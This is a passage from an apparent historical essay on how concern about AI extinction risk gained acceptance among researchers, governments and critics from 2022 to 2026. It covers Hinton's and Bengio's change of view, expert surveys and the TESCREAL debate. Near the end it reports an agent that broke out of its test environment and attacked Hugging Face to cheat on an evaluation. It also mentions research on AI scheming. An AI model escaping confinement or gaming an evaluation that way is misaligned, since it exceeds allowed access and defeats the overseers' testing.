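Russell's history is the best evidence for the capability claim. In the 1990s he asked what would happen if AI succeeded, and most of his colleagues weren't interested. In 2013 he asked the same question in nearly the same words and filled a hall. He was more eminent by then, and Ray Kurzweil and the AAAI panel had made the subject more familiar, but AI itself had changed the most.

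Comparing different speakers in the same years holds the state of AI constant, and it gives the opposite result. In 2014, when Bostrom had a bestseller and Hawking was making headlines, donations to MIRI fell slightly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, less than a tenth of what it gave Russell's new centre. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had serious doubts about MIRI's research, so reputation wasn't the only difference. Still, progress in AI alone can't explain why some of the people giving the warning got attention and money while MIRI, which had been giving it the longest, got little of either.

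The capability claim also doesn't easily explain the views of the people closest to the progress. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had done more than anyone to make deep learning succeed, yet Krueger recalls that all three played down the risk, though Bengio soon came to think it was good for a few people to work on it. If better systems were enough to persuade people, these three should have been among the first to worry. They may have had too much invested in the technology, or they may have known better than outsiders how limited it still was. DeepMind's system, for example, failed at long-range planning tasks that a five-year-old could manage.

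Hinton's answer at the Royal Society in 2015 fits the second explanation better. He told Bostrom he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control such a machine, he said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He had already accepted the most alarming part of the argument, but it wasn't urgent to him because he thought human-level AI was decades away.

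## Acceptance among deep-learning researchers and governments, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton had expected no human-level AI before 2070, but by the spring of 2023 he expected it much sooner. At the end of May, he and Yoshua Bengio signed a public warning about human extinction. The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks.

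The capability claim predicts conversions like these. Two eminent researchers who owed their careers to neither transhumanism nor the Singularity Institute changed their minds within months of impressive new systems appearing, and named those systems as a reason.

### Hinton's reasons

Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so (quoted in Popular Science, *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*). In an interview covered by Fortune (2023), he said that GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any person and could do simple reasoning, and that, at the current rate of progress, it would soon get better.

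His other reason was more theoretical. A neural network stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections, much as a brain seems to. People can't copy these strengths from one head to another, so they have to explain things in sentences. But identical copies of a computer model can each learn something different and then share the changes directly. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes Hinton as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." Bengio, who took up the same argument, puts human speech at 39 bits per second. At that speed, reading out a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years.

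Copies of a neural network could also have pooled their learning in 1990, but networks then did too little for this to matter. In a 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said he had been "quite slow" to see a danger that others had recognized 20 years earlier. He said neural networks were so primitive at that time that it seemed "silly" to worry about them getting smarter than people.

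Hinton didn't say that the people who were worried had put him off. He is also unlikely to drop an idea because it is unfashionable. He told Galanos (2024) that when he was a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, nearly everyone there thought neural networks were a waste of time. He kept promising his supervisor that he would switch to conventional AI if he couldn't make them work in another six months. Stigma therefore doesn't explain well why Hinton took so long to accept AI risk, though it may explain why people less willing to put up with ridicule stayed silent.

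### Bengio's reasons

Bengio is a better test because several people had put the argument to him before 2023. In January 2016 he told Knight, in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that machines were "still so stupid" and that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. He thought the public was connecting impressive demonstrations with science fiction. In his view, a machine that learned from millions of examples improved slowly and in narrow ways, nothing like a program rewriting itself. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

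David Krueger, one of Bengio's doctoral students, was trying to persuade him about AI risk. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, Krueger wrote that he had raised the subject with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". A year later Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar with people who worried about AI risk. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he had particularly enjoyed the economists on the first day, who spoke about automation.

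In 2019 Yoshua Bengio read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. He recalls in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument "intellectually" but went on "looking the other way". Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and he thought it would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it.

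In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that his estimate for when superhuman AI would arrive had fallen from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning. As far as he could tell, the improvement came from more computing power and more or better training, not from any new principle. He had spent over two years on a method to help neural networks reason, and he now had to consider that the remaining gap in reasoning might close soon.

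This sequence separates the effect of who made the argument from the effect of progress in AI better than most of the earlier cases do. In 2019 Bengio heard the argument in calm language from one of the most respectable people in the field, and it didn't change his work. He reconsidered his career in 2023, after AI had advanced. Russell's book may still have mattered, since Bengio already knew what to worry about when he began to expect advanced AI much sooner.

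The FAQ also contains a formula that shows how this could happen. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if so, someone will give one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
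- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will protect people.

The risk is then roughly

A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent. If, to use invented numbers, B is 20%, C is 30% and D is 80%, then raising A from 10% to 50% raises the risk from about 0.9% to about 4.4%. Someone who makes this one change will put the risk over the next decade five times as high, without changing their mind about whether people can control such machines. Hinton's views changed in much this way between 2015 and 2023.

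### Psychological resistance

Bengio attributes his delay only partly to distance in time. He writes in the essay that researchers want to believe their work does good, so they dismiss the thought that it may be destructive or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb". He also mentions that he couldn't stop thinking about the future of his grandchild, who was then 20 months old.

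This obstacle differs from stigma because it would have made the argument unwelcome from anyone. It is hard to test. If resistance rises with how much a person has invested in the field, the founders of deep learning should have been among the last to accept the argument, but two of the three were among the first prominent researchers to do so. Hinton was 75 and leaving his job, which may have made it easier for him, but Bengio was still running a large laboratory.

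LeCun saw the same systems and was not persuaded. He expects people to build obedient machines. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study that collects experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, lists LeCun at 0%, Hinton at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. In the 2025 interview Hinton said 10 to 20%, and called it "just gut". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for producing such numbers. They are rough, but rounding can't explain the gap between LeCun and his two colleagues. Better AI made all three men face the question sooner, but it did not determine their answers.

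### The one-sentence statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the warning that Hinton and Bengio had signed. The 22-word statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

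The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook and the scientists behind AlphaGo and every version of GPT. Meta's leaders, including LeCun, did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page also lists Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel that wanted to reassure the public, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit.

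Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for people who had expressed concern only in private. He kept it short so that experts who disagreed about the details could all sign. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and few people from the leading laboratories had signed it. This time the organizers first approached a few eminent experts, including Hinton, and the statement then spread to the laboratories, where employees signed it.

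The statement resembled a respectability cascade, except that the organizers started with the most respected people. All the names appeared on the same day, so nobody had to be the lone eccentric. The organizers explained in the introduction that it can be difficult to voice concern about the worst risks, and that they wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern.

Krueger, who initiated the statement and is now a professor at the University of Montreal, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons on February 2, 2026 (Krueger 2026). He said that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it, which set back public discussion "by years". He had gone to Montreal hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry, and found that "nobody was really thinking about it".

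His testimony supports the stigma claim more directly than anything Hinton or Bengio has said, and he was a student when they were already famous professors. But he is a campaigner, and his two observations point to different causes. A taboo could explain why researchers who fear for their careers stay quiet, but it isn't needed to explain the silence of those who never think about the subject. He also didn't connect the taboo with transhumanism.

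### What researchers said anonymously

If many researchers were hiding their concern, anonymous surveys should show it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early poll in which respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. But the 170 respondents included people from conferences on general AI, who weren't typical of the field.

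The larger surveys went to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and reported the last in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Another team ran a similar survey in 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The third column gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw an even chance that machines could do essentially every task as well as people. The last column gives the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction.

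| Survey | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those asked) | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% |

The forecast dates barely changed for six years. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, they moved 13 years earlier on one wording of the question and 48 years earlier on another. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in that interval. This is strong evidence that new systems changed the expectations of ordinary researchers as well as those of Hinton and Bengio.

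In both 2016 and 2023, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and half of them put at least 5% on the worst. In 2022 and 2023 Grace's team also asked directly for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 2023 survey used four versions of this question and gave each person two. On every version a majority answered at least 5%, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the version, answered at least 10%.

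In 2016, when Stanford's report called superhuman robots probably impossible, half of the researchers who replied to a survey privately gave at least a one-in-twenty chance to something like extinction. This fits Hendrycks's account that 2023 changed what people would say in public more than what they believed. It is also relevant to Holden Karnofsky's mistake of reading the experts' silence as disagreement.

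The steady 5% is compatible with the capability claim, because progress in AI can make a danger more urgent without changing its eventual probability. In Bengio's formula, better AI raises the chance that superhuman machines arrive within ten years. The 5% answers a question about the long run, which has no deadline, so a researcher who moves the expected arrival from 2060 to 2047 has no reason to change the answer.

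Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority did rise, mostly before the release of ChatGPT. The share of respondents who thought society should prioritise it more was 49% in 2016, 69% in the 2022 survey, which closed before that release, and about 70% in 2023. Most of the increase therefore came in the years that saw Russell's book, the first university centres and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model from 2020. Asked on LessWrong in 2022 whether leading researchers had become more concerned, Krueger thought GPT-3 had helped "somewhat" and also credited a growing awareness of AI's other social effects.

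About five in six of the people contacted for the 2022 and 2023 surveys didn't reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. Someone who has never thought about extinction may write 5% because it looks like a small number. Grace's group, AI Impacts, began as a project connected with MIRI, so even the best measurements of the profession's opinion came from the community whose influence is in dispute.

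### Governments and companies

Within two weeks of the statement's publication, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited it when he proposed international measures on AI, saying, "We must take those warnings seriously." In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini point out that he presented the signatories' view as the experts' view, although experts were deeply divided. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticize the concern's influence on policy. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing of advanced models. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

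By late 2026, people at AI companies were calling for specific government action. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of these companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

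That waiting period is meant to address an intelligence explosion. Amodei still opposes a general pause, and his company still builds frontier models, but he now asks for limits that would bind it as well as its competitors.

His opponents no longer dismiss the subject as science fiction, and they now direct their criticism at a powerful industry rather than a fringe group. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

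American law has changed less than this might suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress as of December 4, 2026, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's version would require approval before release. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican supporter, would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

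On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. A head of government was thus describing an intelligence explosion as a practical concern, though so far in a speech and not in legislation. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and has indicated that this should come before a British AI law.

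### Whether the arguments had to be ready

Defenders of the carrier claim can accept nearly everything Hinton and Bengio say about changing their minds on AI risk. These defenders hold that better machines made people look for an account of the danger, and that one community had spent twenty years preparing one, along with the researchers and organizations to present it.

Bengio wrote in his essay that after ChatGPT led him to shorten his timetable, he "started reading more about AI safety" and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. A literature on the subject already existed, and he thanks Krueger, among others, for help with the essay. Hinton warned that a machine would seek control as a subgoal, an argument Steve Omohundro published in 2008. The argument takes only a few sentences to state, so Hinton may have worked it out himself. Fisher and Severini trace much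 of today's reasoning to Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, including his prediction that competition would drive people to build superintelligent machines first. Such resemblances don't prove influence, but the personal contacts are on record.

The organizations are easier to trace. The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn helped found, published the pause letter of March 2023. When Krueger testified to the Canadian committee in 2026, the other witnesses in that hour were two of the institute's leaders, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, according to openparliament.ca. Worried legislators who wanted advice found people who had been working on the subject for a decade.

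However, concern had spread further than the community's ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), by Severin Field, reports a survey of 111 AI experts. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the community's basic concepts and the usual name for Omohundro's argument. At least 57% of the sample therefore agreed without having heard the term, though some may have known the idea by another name. "Catastrophic risks" also includes terrorists using AI, not just machines that escape control.

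Field also found that the experts least familiar with such concepts were the least concerned. He suggests that this gap in knowledge affects how they judge the risk, which would mean that people become more concerned when they learn the arguments. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. His respondents fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't. Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had disagreed about much the same thing in 2012.

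The atomic physicists started their *Bulletin* within months of Hiroshima with no movement like the singularitarians behind them, which suggests how AI researchers might have acted on their own. Hinton and Bengio had the standing to start something similar after GPT-4, and Hinton's argument about digital copies showed no obvious singularitarian influence. But they would have started in 2023, with no pause letter to sign and far less research on control to read. The statement appeared six months after ChatGPT because Krueger had been worried for more than a decade and Hendrycks already had an organization.

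## The origins as an argument against AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, people who doubted AI risk could ask which leading experts believed in it. After leading experts signed the extinction statement that May, some critics began to ask where the belief had come from. Many of them worked in AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several of their objections to AI alignment research. Some thought elites worry about extinction because no lesser AI disaster is likely to reach them. Others thought the ideologies behind alignment research undermine its "moral and intellectual legitimacy".

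### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known version of this argument came from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined "TESCREAL" as shorthand for the movements they were writing about: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Longtermists, who once included Torres, think our effect on the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres set out the argument in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023, about two weeks after the extinction statement. Torres and Gebru's joint paper followed in *First Monday* in April 2024.

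The argument has four steps:

1. The seven movements amount to one. Each grew out of earlier ones from the late 1980s onwards, and the same people shaped several of them.
2. Their members hope for the same future, in which technology ends death and scarcity and trillions of "posthumans" live among the stars. A superintelligent machine is the most direct way to get there.
3. This hope descends from eugenics, because leading eugenicists of the 20th century developed transhumanism.
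4. It is a large part of the reason why companies are trying to build AGI. "Doomers" such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and "accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen share the hope and differ mainly over how likely the machine is to kill everyone.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres relied on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They have good evidence that the movements shared people. Nick Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropians' discussions, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The link to eugenics is also real. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.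 Torres also found a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' list. Bostrom apologized for the slur in it but, in Torres's view, didn't take back its claim about race and intelligence.

The fourth step is weaker. Sam Altman supports it by crediting Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. But Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google want profits, and the paper concedes that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs. The category is also very broad, since Torres counts as a "TESCREAList" anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Altman, who is building AGI, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop him, both qualify, so the label doesn't predict what a person wants done about AI.

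Gebru and Torres concluded that nobody should try to build AGI. Engineers test a product against its intended uses, but no one can list all the uses of a system that is supposed to do everything, so no one can design adequate tests for it. They urged researchers to build systems with a definite purpose instead. This argument does not depend on Huxley's interest in eugenics, and many people who fear AI risk would agree with it.

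They also concluded that the people building AGI had self-interested reasons to talk about safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, charges that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". On this view, a company that warns of extinction can call itself a safety organization while its products harm people now. The charge may be fair to some companies, but it is little evidence about the danger itself, since a company could exploit a real risk as easily as an imaginary one.

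Gebru and Torres's accounts of the history are also useful because neither wants to flatter the singularitarians. Torres credits longtermists with pioneering AI safety, which is close to the carrier claim, although the Singularity Institute started about a decade before longtermism emerged. Gebru gives some support to the stigma claim. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Torres, she recalled that more than ten years earlier the people who worried about superintelligence "were fringe", and that many in the field laughed at them and at Elon Musk's warnings.

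Gebru heard the argument from an acquaintance who had been to an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel gave the keynote. The acquaintance argued that even a minute chance of extinction outweighs everything else, because so many people could live in the future. Gebru already disliked effective altruism, and Thiel's involvement made her more skeptical. But she also thought the argument itself was ridiculous, and many people who worry about AI risk would reject it in that form too.

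### What the replies established

Ozy Brennan answered Torres in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and accepted part of the thesis. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on very little, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in electing leaders. A name for the shared background would help the peasant follow the debate, but not decide who was right.

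Brennan mainly objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also denied that people worry about AI because they multiply tiny probabilities by enormous future populations. They generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and think it could kill people now alive. Whether people give AI priority over climate change depends on whether they believe it might cause extinction within thirty years, whatever they think about the far future. The dispute is therefore mostly about facts, which the history of transhumanism can't settle.

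According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. If one of the fiercest critics of transhumanism supports that policy, people can support it without being transhumanists.

*TESCREAL*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the TESCREAL idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist, even though the idea implied he was great friends with them.

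Jokes and analogies do not dispose of the material about race and intelligence. If a small group is going to have great influence over a powerful technology, other people have good reason to ask what the group's members think of them. That question is about whom to trust with decisions, and someone could strongly distrust the group and still think that AI might escape human control.

### When the source of a belief matters

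Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy, and critics rarely commit it in a pure form. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, associates fears about superintelligence with science fiction, religion and charlatanism, and repeats an old joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". But he also raises objections that don't depend on where the idea came from, and a defender has to answer them. One is that a program built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom would reply that it doesn't need to, because controlling resources is useful for nearly any goal. Another is that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about.

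However, most people can't check such arguments themselves. They look at who believes them, as Holden Karnofsky did, so it matters whether the believers made up their minds independently. Suppose each of five people has a 20% chance of being wrong on a question. If they all worked it out alone, they will all be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. If four of them took the answer from the fifth, they will all be wrong one time in five, and the four extra endorsements add nothing. An outsider should therefore count Yudkowsky and twenty of his readers as fewer than twenty-one witnesses. Hinton's argument about digital copies that share what they learn adds more independent support, because he seems to have reached it through his own work.

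A critic can fairly say that people in a narrow community may all make the same mistakes. The strength of this criticism depends on how narrow the community is.

### How closed the field is

The issue of *First Monday* that carried the TESCREAL paper also included a study of this community by Ahmed and colleagues, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence* and finds an online forum about AI and the future. The forum's users help her choose a career, and she ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers on the forum in her spare time. The study examines four activities that hold the community together and produce its shared knowledge: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

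Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott make the related argument that effective altruists seek to direct research and redraw the boundaries of expert communities in AI safety, tropical medicine and cultured meat. In 2009 AI's professional society had drawn a boundary that excluded the worried outsiders, but by the 2020s some of those outsiders were deciding who counted as an expert. Every new discipline needs meetings, jobs and prizes, though, so having them doesn't show that its members are mistaken.

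*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, gives more evidence of possible error. The criticism comes from close to the field, because the magazine's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of AI safety research. The article quotes researchers who compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system deceives people to pursue its own aims, with experiments from fifty years ago on language in apes. They noted that a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected superintelligence soon, had written most of the papers reporting scheming, and they warned of "groupthink". They wanted stricter standards because they took the risk seriously.

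The article's sources don't think the field isolated itself only because others shunned it, though academics were certainly suspicious. David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement, said that until quite recently most academics had considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". If safety researchers responded by building their own forums and finding their own donors, stigma helped produce the isolation that critics now hold against them.

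In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Prejudice was not on the list. People who expected AGI within two years also thought that peer review was too slow, and universities couldn't afford the computers. By then the isolation was at least partly a choice, and it hurt the community's reputation in a way that had nothing to do with cryonics. Krueger wrote that LessWrong's unsupported claims, for instance that AI systems will be "rational agents", led some established researchers to think its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident.

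Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one part of the isolation. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together.

| Measure | Result | If the labels were random |
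|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within one side | 83.1% | Significantly lower |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the sides that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first two rows show a real gap between the people who worry about loss of control and the people who worry about discrimination. The third row is weaker evidence of a gap. Roytburg and Miller call the connections between the two sides fragile because so few authors account for them, but the figure is nearly as high when the labels "safety" and "ethics" are shuffled among the same authors. Most networks of this kind depend on a few prolific people for their connections. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 had used the vocabulary of both sides.

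The study doesn't measure whether safety researchers are cut off from the rest of machine learning, but its numbers are fairly encouraging on that point. It found 2,874 papers purely about safety at these conferences, almost 3% of everything published there. Its keywords covered more than AI risk, but the total is still a change from 2009, when the Singularity Institute's people had presented nothing at a leading AI conference. Students have also become more interested in safety. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

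By 2024 some critics of the field said they were the ones the profession had silenced. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the *First Monday* issue and argued that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists seemed to limit what people could say in mainstream computer science. Gebru could have ignored believers in AGI ten years earlier, but she complained that they were now behind so much of the funding that she could not avoid them, and that they were in effect preventing her from doing her job.

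### Washington, and whether another messenger would help

Politicians and their staff tend to know the movement as effective altruism. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article published in Transformer in spring 2026, quotes a former Biden official who told *Politico* that Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as barely to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing senator, while in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil". Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had damaged effective altruism's reputation, and the movement's money and contacts made its influence on policy look secretive. The stigma had partly moved from strange beliefs about immortality and the singularity to the movement's suspected power.

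Some insiders think the suspicion is reasonable. When asked in a survey in about 2024 what mistakes their community was making, 17 prominent people in AI safety most often said that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders couldn't easily tell how far to trust people's stated motives when those motives so often led to the same results as seeking power. Daniel Filan of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked what we would think if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

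An experiment could measure how much the messenger matters. Researchers would give everyone the same short passage about losing control of AI, but tell some readers that a physicist wrote it and others that a transhumanist did. They would separately vary the label, calling the subject "the singularity" for some readers and "AI safety" for others. Random assignment would keep the state of AI the same for every group, which was never true of the historical cases. The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The 2023 survey of AI researchers drew 2,778 replies, slightly too few to compare even two versions.

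Opinion polls can't show whether the messenger matters, because they record what people worry about and not who persuaded them. The campaigners' accounts in Transformer don't settle the question either, and the article acknowledges that there are no hard numbers to show that a more varied movement would find it easier to get laws passed. Akshyae Singh, who trains online video-makers to talk about AI, says that outside Washington and Silicon Valley people mostly respond to the movement with "Who are you guys?" People who have never heard of effective altruism can't hold it against anyone, so an experiment on the general public might find no effect of the messenger even if the effect on officials or professors were large.

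Organizations act as though the messenger matters. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to speak to the public. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. The fear of such associations grew in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted on the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. In 2026, being linked to violence may harm a campaigner more than being linked to cryonics.

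### "Singularity" as good news

The Singularity Institute gave up the word "singularity" in 2013, but leaders of the AI industry are now using it again. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Musk wrote much the same on X. The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

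Altman uses "singularity" differently from Vernor Vinge, who thought nobody could see past it. Altman expects the result to be "hugely positive". In a 2025 post, "The Gentle Singularity", he had described a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine. This is closest to Ray Kurzweil's version, without the sharp break.

The article's sceptic, Brian Jackson of the research firm Info-Tech, answered Altman by saying that the models had been trying to complete a task people had set, that they hadn't chosen their own goals, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. He thought it mattered more whether AI stays aligned with what people intend. Eric Horvitz had compared such talk to the Rapture in 2009, but Jackson discussed what the models had done.

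This is good evidence for the capability claim, because the same word made an AI researcher stop reading the institute's summary in about 2012. It is weaker evidence that the stigma has gone. Altman and Musk can use whatever words they like because they are rich and run AI companies, but a doctoral student might be wise to write "advanced AI" instead. Grba was still repeating the joke about the geeks' rapture in 2025.

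### Opponents of transhumanism who fear AI

Pope Leo XIV, who rejects transhumanism but takes AI risk seriously, is the most prominent counterexample to the claim that concern about AI risk depends on transhumanism. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), his first encyclical, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour. It was published ten days later.

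According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, most of the letter is about the dangers of AI. Leo wants AI "disarmed", by which he means that people should prevent it from dominating humanity, free it from monopolies and open it to debate. The center also reads the letter as continuing a recent series of Catholic warnings about transhumanism and posthumanism. Leo therefore fears AI but also opposes transhumanism, the movement in which organized fear of AI began.

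The Pope's fear is somewhat different, though. A technology can dominate humanity because a few companies own it, even if no machine escapes control, and the demand to break up monopolies is closer to Gebru's position than to Yudkowsky's. The encyclical shows that people can be alarmed about AI without accepting transhumanism, but not that the Pope accepts the whole argument about extinction.

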